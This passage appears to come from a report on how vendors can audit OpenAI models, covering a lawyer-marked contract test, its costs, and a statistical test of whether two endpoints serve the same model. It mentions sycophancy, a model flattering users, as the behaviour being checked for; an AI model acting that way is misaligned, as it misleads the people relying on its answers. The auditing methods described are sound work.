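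If each contract is 10,000 tokens long and each answer, including its reasoning, takes 2,000, the 400 requests use 4 million tokens of input and 800,000 of output. At the price OpenAI set for GPT-6.1 Sol in September 2026 ($2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output), the computing for one round costs $16. The main expense is paying lawyers to confirm the flaws and mark the answers. A vendor should store the confirmed flaws and marked answers on its own systems, because OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it was retiring Evals, its platform for running this kind of test.

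A software vendor that uses a pinned snapshot needs to run the test before adopting it and again before each migration. If the software uses chat-latest instead, the vendor has to repeat the test after every update, when customers are already receiving the new model.

The Chat tab is the hardest to test. OpenAI says the agreement covering ChatGPT Enterprise prohibits extracting data automatically, so a script that fed hundreds of contracts through the Chat tab might break the rules. An employee could paste contracts in by hand, but a test on 50 of them could detect only a difference of about 15 points or more. The company could instead test chat-latest through the API as a stand-in. That test would leave out ChatGPT's system prompt and the rest of the product around the model, which may have made a large difference to GPT-4o's behaviour in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment.

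### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

A customer who only wants to know whether the model has changed can use the method proposed in *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024). The customer sends the same prompts many times to two endpoints (addresses that serve a model) and tests whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source, without having to judge whether any answer is good.

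The test that worked well for them uses a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. It needs a rule for scoring how similar two pieces of text are, and a simple comparison of the characters is enough. Then, for endpoints A and B:

discrepancy² = average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If both endpoints serve the same model, an answer from A resembles B's answers about as much as it resembles A's other answers, and the result is close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.60 within each set but 0.55 between them, the result is 0.60 + 0.60 − (2 × 0.55) = 0.10. To test whether chance could explain the 0.10, the customer pools the answers, splits them at random into two new sets, recalculates the result, and repeats this many times. If almost none of the random splits reaches 0.10, the endpoints probably differ.

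The test had a median power of 77.4% with an average of 10 answers per prompt, across a range of alterations such as storing the weights less precisely or fine-tuning them. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial endpoints that served four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers detectably different from those of Meta's published weights.

OpenAI's customers have no published weights to compare with. A vendor could instead save a few hundred answers on the day it adopts a snapshot and test new answers against them every month. It could also compare the same model from two sellers, because Microsoft offers OpenAI's models and Amazon has offered them through its Bedrock service since June 2026. Comparing chat-latest with gpt-6.2-sol, with the same instructions and reasoning effort, would help check whether they are different models.

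*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) later found limits to this approach when it examined ways to catch a provider that secretly substitutes another model. Subtle changes were hard to detect from the text of the answers alone, and so were substitutions made for only some requests. Log probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each token, gave stronger evidence where an API supplied them. OpenAI does not supply them for GPT-6 Astra, so its customers have to rely on the text.

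A detected difference also has several possible causes. OpenAI's repair of the image encoder in September 2026 would have shown up in a test that used images, although it had nothing to do with flattery. Two endpoints that pass the equality test may also be equally sycophantic. A vendor could therefore run the cheaper equality test every month, and run the contract test only when the equality test detects a difference or a new version arrives.
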